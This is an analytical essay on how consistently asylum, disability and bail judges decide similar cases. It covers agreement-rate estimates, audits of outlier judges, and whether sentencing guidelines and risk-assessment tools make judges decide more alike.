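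The two judges' probabilities of granting asylum only limit how often they would agree, so the estimate also depends on how strongly their decisions are correlated. For example, a judge who grants 60 percent of a certain kind of case and an alternate who grants 40 percent would agree 48 percent of the time if their decisions were independent (0.6 × 0.4 for grants, plus 0.4 × 0.6 for refusals).

Two real judges deciding the same case would see the same testimony and documents, which the database doesn't contain. If a moving, well-documented story makes both more likely to grant, they will agree more often than they would if their decisions were independent. Auerbach and Sobel had to assume how strong this effect is. Their preferred assumption is that the unrecorded evidence pulls two judges' decisions together as much as the recorded facts do.

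| Assumption about evidence that the database lacks | Estimated agreement |
|---|---|
| It pushes the two judges apart as much as the grant rates allow | 62.7% |
| It has no effect, so the judges decide independently | 73% |
| It pulls them together as much as the recorded facts do (preferred) | 78.2% |
| It pulls them together three times as much | 85.9% |
| It pulls them together as much as the grant rates allow | 88.4% |

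In West Los Angeles, judges granted 8.8 percent of applications, and estimated agreement between them was above 80 percent even if they decided independently. In New York, judges granted 55.8 percent, and estimated agreement under the same assumption was about 60 percent. Auerbach and Sobel treat New York as the exception, and say that even there the large differences are confined to six of the 20 busiest judges. They conclude that blanket condemnation of the immigration judges as partial and unprofessional is "largely unsubstantiated".

 

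The paper's best evidence of agreement between judges comes from Washington rather than Los Angeles. Washington judges granted about a third of applications, which left plenty of room to disagree, yet their estimated rate of agreement is 78 percent if they decided independently and close to 95 percent under the preferred assumption. The results for Baltimore are similar. Judges in these two courts were neither refusing everyone nor deciding at random.

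### What 78 percent agreement leaves out

An agreement rate of 78.2 percent means that the two judges would have decided 21.8 percent of the 92,218 applications differently, or about 20,000. Even if they agreed as often as their grant rates permit, they would disagree on 11.6 percent, or more than 10,000 applications.

That minimum is close to the 13 or 14 percent implied by GAO's figures for the same years and kind of applicant. GAO reported the gap between a very generous judge and a very strict one, while Auerbach and Sobel reported how an average pair of judges compares, and the two sets of numbers are compatible. The dispute is mostly about whether one case in five is a scandal or a respectable result.

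The average agreement rate also doesn't show how the risk is spread among applicants. Auerbach and Sobel suggest imagining eight judges, seven of whom would decide a case the same way. Two of the eight picked at random would agree 75 percent of the time. If every case were like that, each applicant would face a modest risk of getting the judge who disagrees with the rest. But an average of 78 percent would also result if judges were unanimous in 56 cases out of 100 and evenly split in the other 44. In that court, the choice of judge would decide the outcome in nearly half of all cases. The estimates can't distinguish the two courts, and the second would benefit far more from a good decision aid, or from anything else that helped judges with the hard cases.

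New York is also a large exception, with more than a third of the applications in the courts studied. The typical gap there between a judge and the alternate was 21 points, so two New York judges couldn't have agreed on more than about 79 percent of cases, whatever the missing evidence contained. Most of the busy judges who were not among the six outliers differed from their colleagues by around 18 points on a given kind of case. They were stricter on some kinds and more lenient on others, so their overall grant rates were only about 4 points from their colleagues'. Comparing overall rates would therefore miss most of these differences. Agreement in Chicago was barely better than in New York, at 63 percent if judges decided independently and about 68 percent under the preferred assumption.

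Auerbach and Sobel's analysis treats every outcome except a grant as "not granted". In their data, judges granted 29.6 percent of the applications and denied only 10.3 percent. Applicants withdrew 17.5 percent and abandoned 6.4 percent, and the remaining 36.2 percent ended in other ways, such as a transfer or an administrative closure. So if a case would have been closed for administrative reasons whichever judge had it, any two judges count as agreeing on it, although neither would have ruled on the claim.

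Suppose that 60 of 100 cases would end without a ruling whichever judge heard them, and that two judges would disagree about 15 of the other 40. Their outcomes would match in 85 percent of all 100 cases, but in only 62.5 percent of the 40 they would decide.

Leaving out withdrawn and abandoned cases creates a different bias, which is why Auerbach and Sobel kept them. Fischman found that applicants in New York were more likely to withdraw or abandon their claims when they had drawn a judge who rarely granted asylum, so dropping those cases makes strict judges look more generous than they are. GAO also kept the cases, while Ramji-Nogales and colleagues dropped them. Keeping every case fairly measures how much the judge affects an applicant's chance of getting asylum, but it exaggerates how often judges agree about whether someone is a refugee.

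A judge's grant rate can change several times over depending on which cases are counted. Fitzpatrick and colleagues report that one recently appointed Chicago judge had granted 13 of his 802 cases, denied 212 and ruled 511 abandoned. His grant rate is 5.8 percent if only grants and denials count, and 1.6 percent if all 802 cases do. Differences in which cases are counted probably also explain much of the gap between their national rate of 2.1 percent for 2026 and TRAC's 5.5 percent for June.

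Finally, the preferred estimate depends on judges reacting to evidence in the same direction. That is plausible for a medical report on torture scars but less so for testimony, because one judge may take a detailed, fluent account as a sign of truth and another as a sign of rehearsal. The low end of the range, 62.7 percent, applies only if judges read the missing evidence in opposite ways as often as possible, which is implausible. But a figure somewhat below 78 percent is as easy to defend as one somewhat above it.

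Auerbach and Sobel make a good case that asylum in general is not a matter of chance. Their case that the differences in grant rates are minor is weaker, particularly for the court that hears the most cases.

### Agreement in a court that refuses nearly everyone

The courts with the highest agreement in the study were mostly those with the lowest grant rates. In Charlotte, where judges granted asylum to about one applicant in a thousand, agreement was almost perfect. This doesn't show that the denials were correct, because agreement would have been just as high if every applicant had been a refugee.

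By 2026, grant rates in much of the country had fallen toward Charlotte's. In June, judges denied 94.1 percent of the claims they decided, and 771 people won, fewer than a quarter as many as three years earlier. The table takes the national grant rate at three dates and shows what would happen if two judges both granted claims at that rate and decided independently.

| | August 2024 | August 2025 | June 2026 |
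|---|---|---|---|
| National grant rate | 38.2% | 19.2% | 5.5% |
| Highest possible disagreement rate | 76% | 38% | 11% |
| Disagreement rate if judges chose independently | 47% | 31% | 10% |
| Share of one judge's grants that the other would refuse, if independent | 62% | 81% | 94.5% |

Officials would be proud of the third row, where agreement rises from 53 to 90 percent in under two years, although the imaginary judges never know who is a refugee. The last row shows what has happened to the people with a chance of winning. Real judges don't choose independently, so their true figures must be better than these, but the arithmetic affects them in the same direction. When grants are this rare, the share of one judge's approvals that a colleague would reject, which Norris reported for Canada, is more informative than the agreement rate.

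Much of the new uniformity came from replacing judges. According to The New York Times' *Immigration judges are purged as Trump speeds deportations*, the judges the administration dismissed had granted asylum to 46 percent of applicants during its term, those it kept had granted 15 percent, and its new hires about 6 percent. If their caseloads were similar, a dismissed judge and a kept one would have disagreed about at least 31 percent of cases, and a kept judge and a new hire about at least 9 percent. TRAC counts 743 judges who decided asylum cases in the 2026 fiscal year, only 322 of whom were serving before President Trump took office. Documented's *Trump Admin Fired NYC Immigration Judges With the Highest Asylum Grant Rates* reports that the firings helped pull the New York court's average grant rate below 60 percent.

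The extra refusals were not necessarily all wrong. The mix of applicants changed, although The New York Times found that broad declines remained after adjusting for nationality, detention and date of entry. The law changed as well. NPR's *An immigration court few have heard of is quietly shaping policy* (2026) describes how the administration cut the Board of Immigration Appeals by nearly half, filled it with its own appointees, and used its published rulings to narrow the grounds for relief. Eva Saltzman, a Chicago judge dismissed in July 2026, told Fitzpatrick and colleagues that under those rulings she had been refusing people who would clearly have qualified a few years earlier. In Fischman's terms, the Board had moved cases from the group where the law requires a grant to the group where it requires a refusal. Comparing judges cannot show whether the Board read the statute correctly.

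Fischman gives the example of a court with two judges who decide every case wrongly in the same way, so they are perfectly consistent. If a third judge who decides every case correctly joins them, the court becomes less consistent but more accurate.

The Times describes a possible real example of that third judge. Christopher Day, an Army Reserve lawyer, became a temporary immigration judge in October 2025 and granted asylum at a far higher rate than any other temporary judge. The department dismissed him within two months. His departure would have lowered the disagreement rate among the temporary judges, regardless of whether he or his colleagues had decided the cases correctly.

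## Disability and bail: how much of the spread is error

Disability judges have more detailed rules than asylum judges and better protection from dismissal, yet their grant rates are at least as far apart. GAO's *Social Security Disability* (2017) covers about 3.3 million decisions on adults' claims in fiscal years 2007 to 2015. A generous judge, at the 95th percentile for allowing claims, had an allowance rate 55 percentage points higher than a strict judge at the 5th percentile. GAO then estimated a typical claim's chances before each judge, using average values for the claimant's age, diagnosis and work history, the hearing office, the local economy and other factors. The generous judge would have an 88 percent chance of allowing the claim and the strict judge a 42 percent chance, so 46 of the 55 points remained.

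Few claimants draw a judge that extreme. If judges' rates roughly follow a bell curve, a 46-point gap between those two judges implies that two judges picked at random would typically differ by about 16 points. Such a pair would decide at least one in six typical claims differently, and probably more.

TRAC's *Social Security Awards Depend More on Judge than Facts* goes further, concluding from nearly two million cases that in many hearing offices the judge often matters more than the facts. GAO's figures support this only for judges near the extremes. Claimants with multiple sclerosis won 80 percent of their cases and claimants with asthma won 44 percent, a difference more than twice as large as the gap between two typical judges. The average judge's allowance rate also fell from 70 percent in 2008 to 55 percent in 2015, so waiting a few years could lower a claimant's chances about as much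 as drawing a stricter judge.

Most contested claims are about how severe an impairment is or what work the claimant can still do, and the agency's data don't record either. A judge might look generous because her claimants were sicker. Random assignment makes this unlikely over hundreds of cases, and GAO analysed only cases that the agency's rules assign in rotation. Regional differences in health care or heavy industry don't explain much either, because a typical claim's chances varied by only 19 percentage points between hearing offices, compared with 46 between judges.

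A more recent report, published by the SSA Office of the Inspector General in 2025, found a similar spread. The 1,062 judges who closed more than 200 cases in fiscal year 2023 allowed 57 percent of claims on average, with individual rates ranging from 6 to 95 percent. If the judges had all been identical and had decided only 160 claims each, chance alone would typically have produced rates from about 44 to about 70 percent. In one hearing office, one judge allowed 91 percent of claims and another allowed 21 percent. If their claims were similar, the two would have disagreed on at least 70 of every 100.

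The highest allowance rates can mislead, however, because they leave out claims that judges dismiss, for instance when a claimant withdraws or misses the hearing. One of the 12 most generous judges allowed 140 of the 160 claims he or she decided, or 88 percent, which was 31 points above average. The judge dismissed another 113. Counting the dismissals, 51 percent of this judge's claimants won benefits, about 8 points above the national figure of about 43 percent.

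The outliers also change over time. The Inspector General's 2012 and 2017 reports covered the judges with the highest and lowest rates, and none of those judges was among the 24 outliers of 2023. Some had left the job, but others' rates had changed, so a judge's severity is not fixed. Retraining or removing this year's outliers may do little to prevent new ones.

### What the Appeals Council checks

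The Inspector General's auditors called the 24 outliers' decisions "generally accurate" because most of these judges had Appeals Council agreement rates above 70 percent. How well that rate measures accuracy depends on what the Council checks when it reviews a decision.

A disability judge decides whether the evidence makes it more likely than not that the claimant is disabled. Apart from checking for legal errors, the Council asks only whether "substantial evidence" supports the decision, meaning enough evidence for a reasonable person to accept the conclusion, even if another reasonable person would reject it.

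Suppose a 52-year-old warehouse worker with a high-school education has a bad back. His own doctor writes that he can stand for two hours a day, and a medical consultant who has read his file writes that he can stand for six. One judge trusts the doctor who examined him and finds that he can do only sedentary work, which makes him disabled under the agency's grids. Another judge trusts the consultant because the scans show only moderate damage, and finds that he can do light work, which makes him not disabled under the same grids. Each judge has weighed both opinions, given a reason supported by a doctor's report and applied the right rule, so a reviewer could uphold either decision without deciding how long the man can stand.

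The Council also sees a lopsided sample of each judge's work, because claimants rarely appeal when they win. According to GAO, only about 2.6 percent of the requests for review in fiscal year 2016 concerned decisions at least partly favourable to the claimant. The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Oversight of Administrative Law Judge Decisional Quality* (2017) compares two judges who each closed more than 500 cases in a year. The number of cases the Council reviewed equalled 30 percent of the number closed for the stricter judge, but only 5 percent for the more generous one.

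This makes the agreement rate almost useless for telling whether a judge is too generous. If a judge allows 90 of 100 claims, the ten refusals are probably the weakest claims. The Council might uphold nine of them, giving the judge a 90 percent agreement rate, even if 30 of the 90 successful claimants could have gone back to work. The rate is more informative for strict judges, because it covers the refusals that people complain about, but it can't show whether another judge would have granted those claims.

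The 70 percent threshold is also below the agency's 2016 goal of 85 percent and the national average of 88 percent. For some of the 24 outliers, the rate is also based on very few cases, since the Council had reviewed between 2 and 159 decisions for each. But a decision that the Council sends back is not necessarily wrong. In the Inspector General's sample of 50 such cases, claimants won 21 at the second attempt, and judges denied 22 again and dismissed 7.

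Agency reviewers had examined between 35 and 61 decisions by each of 12 of the 24 outlier judges, seven generous and five strict. They found problems including missing evidence for the judges' findings and incomplete files. The SSA Office of the Inspector General didn't check whether these criticisms were right or say how common the problems were, but the criticisms are hard to reconcile with the description "generally accurate".

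### Reading the files again

Finding wrongful grants requires rereading decisions that nobody appealed. The SSA Office of the Inspector General did this in *Administrative Law Judges with Both High Dispositions and High Allowance Rates* (2014). It identified 44 judges who, in at least two of the seven years studied, had closed 700 or more cases and allowed at least 85 percent. Auditors then reviewed a random sample of 275 of these judges' grants. They thought the judge had properly justified the decision in 31 cases but not in 216. The other 28 files lacked key documents.

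The agency's quality reviewers reread the 216 doubtful cases and would have let 88 stand, reversed only five outright and sent 108 back for a new decision. Using the results of earlier cases that the Council had sent back, the auditors estimated that 38 of the 275 claimants, or about 14 percent, should not have won. Applied to the 44 judges' grants over seven years, that rate came to roughly 24,900 people and $2 billion.

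So these judges made costly mistakes, but the mistakes don't explain all of their extra grants. Of every 100 claims such a judge decides, at least 85 succeed, and about 12 of those should have failed. That leaves at least 73 sound grants, more than the average judge allowed in any year GAO studied, though the comparison is rough because GAO left out claims that judges granted without a hearing. Perhaps these judges received stronger claims, or average judges wrongly refused some people, or many files could reasonably go either way.

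Older evidence suggests that generous judges make more mistakes of this kind. In 1982 the Social Security Administration reported to Congress on a sample of 3,600 recent decisions that two of its units had reviewed. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's opinion in *Ass'n of Administrative Law Judges v. Heckler* (1984), the Appeals Council would have changed grants by judges with above-average allowance rates more often than grants by their colleagues. But the Council's view was not a neutral measure of error. The agency later planned a review programme that drew 63 percent of its cases from individually selected judges, and the judges' association sued.

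From fiscal year 2009 to 2015, the Social Security Administration ran a fairer check. Its reviewers read a national sample of decisions and calculated how often they agreed with the grants and how often with the refusals. The last round covered 600 decisions and cost $1.7 million. The agency's *Annual Data for Disability Case Review of Administrative Law Judge Hearing Decisions* notes that it had stopped the review by 2019. A sample that size is too small to assess individual judges, but it could have shown whether judges as a group were leaning towards refusals or grants.

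### Matching bail cases in Houston

Nobody has reread thousands of bail decisions in this way, so researchers have looked for pairs of similar cases. Manchanda and colleagues studied Harris County after the settlement that ended its rigid bail schedule. Most people arrested there for minor offences are now released without a hearing. The rest, such as those accused of domestic violence or of a new offence while on release, go before a magistrate, who either grants a personal bond, which requires no money up front, or sets an amount they must pay. The researchers collected 22,361 of these cases from 2020 to 2025 and analysed the decisions of the 21 magistrates who had handled enough of them. The magistrates refused a personal bond in 82.5 percent of cases.

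The researchers fitted small decision trees to each magistrate's decisions. These trees predict a ruling from the answers to up to five yes-or-no questions, such as whether the defendant is under 25 or has a warrant on record. The trees matched at least 85 percent of decisions for 17 of the 21 magistrates. The researchers take this as evidence that judges already behave much like algorithms.

That figure overstates how well the trees fit, because the researchers first removed the 18 percent of cases that every good tree had got wrong. A tree that matches 85 percent of the remaining 82 cases in every 100 matches only about 70 of the original 100. The best trees fitted to all the cases matched between about 60 and 99 percent of a magistrate's decisions, so some magistrates evidently follow a simple pattern and others don't.

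The researchers justified the removal by pointing to 100 discarded cases they had read, all of which had wrong or missing data. In one pair of family-assault cases with the same legal classification, a magistrate released a man who had slammed a car door on a woman's ankle and refused a personal bond to a man who had repeatedly punched his wife and hit their baby. The database recorded no difference in severity. The missing detail is a convincing explanation of that pair, but the researchers could probably have found an explanation for almost any case this way, because magistrates have to give reasons when they demand money, and the reasons naturally mention details that no database holds. Even a magistrate who was harsh because of a bad morning would have written something sensible on the form. The researchers could have tested this by also reading 100 cases the trees had predicted correctly,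 to see whether missing facts were less common there.

To compare magistrates, the researchers took a case, found a similar one before the same magistrate and another before a different magistrate, and checked whether the rulings matched. They did this about 1,000 times for each pair of magistrates, judging similarity mainly by age, offence type and a few other important facts. The rulings matched 76 percent of the time when the magistrate was the same and about 55 percent when the magistrates were different.

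The researchers describe 55 percent as close to random guessing, which is right only if grants and refusals are equally common. Two magistrates who each refused 82.5 percent of people at random would agree 71 percent of the time (0.825² for refusals plus 0.175² for grants). Real magistrates applying the same law should not agree much less often than that. The matched cases probably had a more even mix of grants and refusals than the full set, in which case neither the 76 nor the 55 percent figure would hold for ordinary cases.

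The 21-point difference between the two figures is better evidence than either figure alone. Matching on recorded facts treats the man with the car door and the man who punched his wife as the same case, so even a perfectly consistent magistrate would seem to contradict himself. If missing facts made the two decisions as likely to differ as to agree in 48 of every 100 matched pairs, he would score 76 percent. The same missing facts also lower the score between magistrates. If they lower both scores equally, the 21-point difference must come from the magistrates.

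Differences between the cases may not lower both scores equally. The researchers trained a program to guess from the facts of a case which magistrate had heard it, and it was right 12.7 percent of the time, compared with 4.8 percent by chance. Magistrates' caseloads differed, for example, in the shares of defendants who were poor and whom immigration authorities wanted to hold. Two cases from different magistrates are therefore probably less alike than two from the same one, so some of the 21 points may reflect the cases.

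The sharpest disagreements occurred in particular kinds of case. Two magistrates' decision trees, applied to the same cases, predicted different rulings in 305 of 326 cases in which the defendant was 24 or younger, was accused of assaulting a relative and had at most one earlier warrant. These are predictions rather than real rulings, but they suggest that the two magistrates consistently treat young defendants like these differently.

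### Values and skill

The Houston data don't record what happened after release, so they don't show which of those two magistrates is right about young defendants. One magistrate might release a 20-year-old because she underestimates the danger, and another because he thinks jail does more harm to someone that age. The first has made a factual mistake, but the second may know the risk and accept it.

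Suppose 100 defendants come to court. Forty have a 5 percent chance of missing their next hearing, 40 have a 20 percent chance, and 20 have a 50 percent chance.

| Judge | Releases | Expected missed court dates |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious, and good at spotting risk | The safest 40 | 2 |
| Lenient, and good at spotting risk | The safest 80 | 10 |
| Cautious, but unable to spot risk | 40 people at random | 8 |

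The two judges who are good at spotting risk have release rates 40 points apart, and neither has misjudged anybody. They disagree about how much jail is justified to prevent missed court dates, and data can't settle that. The two cautious judges have identical release rates but would disagree about roughly 48 of the 100 defendants, and the people released by the unskilled judge miss four times as many court dates as those released by the skilled one. A table of release rates would show the difference in values but not the difference in skill, which is more serious.

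Real judges are harder to sort, because one who jails many people may care a great deal about preventing missed court dates or may greatly overestimate how often they happen. A 2022 draft of Rambachan's *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* shows that without further assumptions researchers can never prove that a judge has mispredicted, because some set of values or private knowledge about defendants could always explain the decisions.

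His solution is to assume that judges' values may depend on a few facts, such as a defendant's race and age, and that they use everything else in the file only to judge risk. He can then compare defendants of the same race and age group and look for judges who release riskier people than the ones they jail.

1. Among defendants whose records look safest, the most lenient judges release 95 of 100, and 5 of those miss court. Even if all 5 jailed defendants would have missed it too, the total can't be more than 10.
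2. Another judge, whose 100 defendants are similar because of random assignment, jails 40. Of the 60 she releases, 4 miss court. At most 6 of the 40 she jailed would have done so, or 15 percent.
3. Among defendants whose records look riskiest, she releases 50, and 20 of them miss court, or 40 percent.

The judge has released people with a 40 percent risk of missing court and jailed people with a risk of at most 15 percent. No single level of caution explains both choices. Private information she picked up in court doesn't explain them either, because the people she released still missed far more court dates than the people she jailed could have.

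Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, applied the test to the 25 busiest judges in New York City's bail courts from November 2008 to November 2013, each of whom had heard at least 5,000 cases. Because running 25 tests produces some failures by chance, they used a strict correction for multiple testing.

| Facts that judges' values may depend on | Judges who fail the test | Without the correction |
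|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 48% |
| Race | 24% | 48% |
| Race and age | 20% | 48% |
| Race and whether the charge is a felony | 32% | 56% |

The lowest of the corrected figures comes from the published version of *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan 2024), which found that at least 20 percent of judges (five of them) made prediction mistakes. Counting re-arrests as well as missed court dates raised the figure to at least 64 percent. That is weaker evidence of error, because New York law required judges to consider only the risk of flight, so a judge who ignored the risk of re-arrest may have been obeying the law.

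The assumption about values can also fail. A mother of small children may be more likely to miss court, and jailing her may do more harm. If a judge releases her for her children's sake, the test can count the release as a prediction mistake, because the data contain nothing about her family.

The mistakes were concentrated among the defendants who should have been easiest to judge. Every judge who failed the test did so most clearly in the safest or riskiest fifth of cases. Where the direction of the error was clear, the judges had treated the safest and riskiest defendants too much alike, as Kleinberg and colleagues had also found. No judge failed when the researchers tested only the middle of the range, so the differences between judges there could all be differences in values.

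But a judge can pass the test and still misjudge risk. A judge who thinks every defendant is twice as risky as they really are will rank them correctly, so he will pass and appear cautious. The test therefore understates how many judges misjudge risk. It also can't establish how much of the gap between strict and lenient judges is error.

In Rambachan's simulations, automating only the extreme cases in which judges made mistakes improved the worst-case result by up to 20 percent, while automating every case could make it up to 25 percent worse.

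The law gives bail judges more room to apply their own values than it gives disability judges. New York's bail law named no acceptable percentage of risk, so a judge who detains people above a 15 percent risk and one who detains them only above 30 percent can both be following it. A disability judge has to ask whether the claimant is more likely than not to be disabled, so one who demands near-certainty, or who grants benefits whenever there is any doubt, is applying the wrong test. More of the 46-point range between disability judges should therefore count as error than the same range would in a bail court. But with no record of whether the claimants could have worked, nobody can tell how much of that error comes from judges being too strict and how much from their being too generous.

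## Whether judges given a tool decide more alike

A tool can make judges decide more alike only if it changes their decisions in roughly the same way. Suppose two judges each grant 40 percent of claims, and their court adopts a tool that recommends granting 20 percent. If one judge follows every recommendation and the other ignores them all, the gap between their grant rates grows from zero to 20 percentage points, even though the tool treats similar cases the same way.

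Whether a tool makes judges decide more alike depends on which judges follow it and how often. The table assumes that the tool recommends granting 20 percent of each judge's cases.

| Grant rates without the tool | Who follows it | Grant rates with the tool | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% and 40% | First judge always, second never | 20% and 40% | 0 to 20 points |
| 40% and 40% | Both, half the time | 30% and 30% | None |
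| 60% and 20% | Both, half the time | 40% and 20% | 40 to 20 points |
| 60% and 20% | Second judge always, first never | 60% and 20% | None |

The first two rows are examples of a general rule. Let two judges each grant a share *g* without the tool, let the tool recommend granting a share *t*, and let the judges follow it in shares *w*₁ and *w*₂ of their cases, picked without regard to the merits. The first judge's grant rate becomes *g* + *w*₁(*t* − *g*), and the second's becomes *g* + *w*₂(*t* − *g*), so

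gap = |*w*₁ − *w*₂| × |*t* − *g*|.

Uneven use of a tool therefore does the most damage when its recommendations differ greatly from judges' current practice. This is a problem for reformers, who usually adopt a tool when they want judges to decide very differently.

A wider gap in grant rates doesn't always mean more disagreement. If the two judges who grant 40 percent decide independently both before and after one of them adopts the tool, their disagreement falls from 48 percent of cases to 44 percent. If they always agreed before, they disagree about at least 20 percent of cases afterward.

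### Rules that judges had to follow

The clearest evidence on a tool that judges had to obey comes from the American federal sentencing guidelines, because researchers compared judges before and after the guidelines took effect. In the 1974 experiment, 50 federal judges read identical files, and their sentences for one offender ranged from three to twenty years in prison. In 1984 Congress created a commission to write the guidelines, which took effect in November 1987.

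*Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity* (Anderson, Kling and Stith, 1999) describes the guidelines as a grid of 258 boxes. The judge scores the seriousness of the crime and the offender's record, and the box where the two scores meet gives a range of sentences. The top of the range is about 25 percent above the bottom, so a range that starts at 48 months ends at about 60. Judges could go outside the range only in limited circumstances, such as when the offender had helped prosecute someone else and the prosecutor agreed to a lower sentence.

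Anderson and colleagues compared judges in the same district office, using randomly assigned cases. The average sentences of two typical judges differed by 17 percent, or 4.9 months, in 1986 and 1987, and by 11 percent, or 3.9 months, from 1988 to 1993. The gap shrank by about a third as a percentage but by only a fifth in months, because sentences were getting longer. These figures imply that the average sentence rose from about 29 months to about 35.

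A second study, by Hofer, Blackwell and Ruback, found a similar improvement. Yang (2013), in *Have Inter-Judge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?*, reports their result that the judge accounted for 2.32 percent of the variation in sentences in 1984–85 and 1.24 percent in 1994–95. Both shares look small because most of the variation comes from differences between crimes. Taking their square roots shows that a judge one standard deviation harsher than average lengthened sentences by about 15 percent of the overall standard deviation before the guidelines and about 11 percent after.

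A binding rule table made judges decide more alike, but modestly. Some of the change may have come from the mandatory minimum sentences that Congress was passing at about the same time, which also limit judges. Before the guidelines, parole officials could release two prisoners with different sentences after similar periods, so differences in time served may have been smaller than the sentences suggest. Anderson and colleagues did not try to measure this.

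Some of the variation may also have moved to prosecutors. One prosecutor might charge a defendant with an offence that carries a ten-year minimum, while another might charge the same defendant in a way that leads to five years. When judges have little room to adjust the sentence, the prosecutor's choice matters more, and a comparison between judges won't show differences between prosecutors. Stephen Trott, a senior Justice Department official, urged the commission in 1987 to leave judges little discretion. According to Anderson and colleagues, by 1994 he was a judge and had concluded that "the cure is worse than the disease".

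The next period is more useful for judging decision aids, because judges still had the guidelines but no longer had to follow them. In 2005 the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Booker* that the mandatory guidelines violated the right to a jury trial, and made them advisory. In 2007 it told appeals courts not to presume that a sentence outside the guideline range was unreasonable, and allowed judges to depart from the range on the ground that they disagreed with the commission's policy.

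Yang matched three sets of records to link more than 600,000 defendants, sentenced from 2000 to 2009, to their judges. Being assigned a judge one standard deviation harsher than average added 2.6 months to a sentence before *Booker* and 5.3 months after the 2007 decisions. The version Yang published in 2014 covers almost 400,000 defendants.

If judges' severity roughly follows a bell curve, Yang's figures imply that two judges picked at random typically differed by about 3 months before *Booker* and 6 months afterwards. That is at least as large as the 4.9 months that Anderson and colleagues found before the guidelines existed. The comparison is rough, because the studies used different courts and methods, and sentences changed in between. But it gives little reason to think that an advisory table kept most of the benefit of the binding one.

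Part of the increase in differences between judges came from their uneven use of the guidelines. Yang describes a study by Ryan Scott of ten Boston judges who all had the same sentencing table. Some kept sentencing below the recommended range about 16 percent of the time, as they had before *Booker*, while others increased their rate to as much as 53 percent. Yang also found that prosecutors contributed to the differences through their use of mandatory minimums.

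In a 2010 survey that Yang cites, 75 percent of federal trial judges said that the advisory system best achieved the purposes of sentencing, and 3 percent preferred the mandatory one.

Disability judges have had a binding table of rules, known as the grids, since 1979, so the 46-point range that GAO found between generous and strict judges exists even with the grids in force. The grids do make some disagreements irrelevant. If one judge thinks that a 40-year-old with a high-school education can do only sedentary work and another thinks he can do light work, he is not disabled under the grids either way. But for the 52-year-old warehouse worker, the same disagreement decides the claim. A judge who knows the grids and feels strongly about a claimant can also reach the desired result without breaking a rule, by making the finding that leads to it.

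Another kind of tool checks a judge's work without recommending a result. The Social Security Administration's Insight software scans draft decisions for possible errors, such as citing a job that demands more than the judge says the claimant can do. Catching these errors should mean that the Appeals Council sends back fewer decisions. But the two judges who disagreed about how long the warehouse worker could stand might both write drafts without any such error, and the software would then have nothing to flag in either.

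### Recommendations that judges can ignore

Most bail tools are advisory. In June 2011, Kentucky required its judges to consider a risk score when setting bail, and made release without money bail the default for defendants with low or moderate scores. Judges could override this default. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) calculated that the share of these defendants released before trial would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had always followed the default. The share rose by only 4 points, from 63 to 67 percent, and within a couple of years it was lower than before the law.

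The typical Kentucky judge released only 37 percent of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. Some judges released more than 70 percent this way and others almost none, although the recommendation was the same for all of these defendants.

Virginia had a similar experience with a tool it adopted in 2002 to pick out the safest quarter of people convicted of drug, theft and fraud offences, so that judges could give them probation or a shorter jail term. Stevenson and Doleac found that the share of eligible offenders who received these lighter sentences went from 34 to 33 percent. The strictest judges gave them to about 20 percent of the offenders the tool recommended, and the most lenient to almost 70 percent.

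These ranges show that judges used the tools very unevenly, but not that the tools widened the differences between them. The judges sat in different counties and saw different defendants, and some Virginia judges may have had few local alternatives to jail. Stevenson and Doleac doubt that this shortage explains much, since rates were also low in many of the most populous counties. More importantly, they don't report how far apart the same judges were before the tools arrived, so the spread could have been even larger then.

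In Kentucky, the effect on bail itself was larger than the modest effect on release. Judges there were already receiving risk scores before June 2011, when a new law added a recommendation based on them. The state calculated the scores in the same way before and after the law. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) could therefore estimate the effect of the recommendation separately from that of the scores.

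1. Compare defendants who scored just below the cut-off for high risk with those who scored just above it. After June 2011, only the first group came with a recommendation against money bail.
2. Subtract any difference that already existed between the two groups before June 2011, since the "high risk" label could have influenced judges then too. Decisions not to require money rose by about 40 percent for the defendants just below the cut-off.
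3. Allow for judges who hadn't looked at the scores until the law made them. Albright estimated that judges had already been using the scores in about 80 percent of cases, by measuring how sharply decisions changed at the border between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation doesn't.

After this correction, Albright found that the recommendation alone increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent for defendants near the cut-off. Albright also looked at people charged with minor offences who had no risk factors. Judges can't have learned much from their scores, because these defendants were obviously low-risk, yet lenient decisions about them rose by about 15 percentage points.

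Albright's findings and those of Stevenson and Doleac can both be right. A defendant who would once have paid $500 and gone home may now go home without paying. That changes the outcome Albright measures but not the share of people released before trial.

Albright argues that judges get less of the blame for a decision when they follow a recommendation. Voters may punish a judge who releases someone without bail if that person then commits a robbery, but a judge who followed the state's recommendation can point to it. A judge who was strict mainly for fear of blame should then become more lenient, while one who is strict on principle would have no reason to. Recommendations could therefore reduce the differences between judges that come from fear of blame. Albright's estimates are averages across judges, so they don't show whether strict judges changed more than lenient ones.

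An advisory tool's effect also depends on whether anyone keeps promoting it. According to Esthappan's *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2024), Megan Stevenson's earlier study of Kentucky found that judges' use of the tool rose sharply, then fell just as sharply as officials' initial support waned. Stevenson and Doleac contrast Kentucky and Virginia with New Jersey, where jail populations fell steeply after a reform that included a risk tool. New Jersey's governor appoints its judges, and two successive governors supported the reform, whereas Kentucky's trial judges have to win elections. But New Jersey changed much more than its risk tool, so the comparison is weak evidence about the tool itself.

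Esthappan interviewed 27 judges from four large criminal courts in 2022 and 2023 and found that they used risk scores selectively, often to justify a harsh decision. A judge might cite a high score when ordering detention but not mention a low one. In that case the score changes the judge's stated reasons but not the decision. The last row of the first table shows the same result, where a strict judge follows a strict tool and the gap doesn't change.

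Judges may also overestimate how often they follow recommendations. In a national survey that Esthappan cites, 79 percent of judges said they always or often decided in line with their tool. In Kentucky, the typical judge departed from the default about two-thirds of the time. The survey covered other courts and tools, but the contrast is a reason to prefer court records to judges' own accounts.

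### Which overrides help

A judge who overrides the tool may be correcting it, for example by releasing a man with a high risk score because his sister has promised to drive him to court. But overrides can also bring back the arbitrary differences that the tool was meant to remove, such as when a judge jails a man with a low score because the judge had a bad morning.

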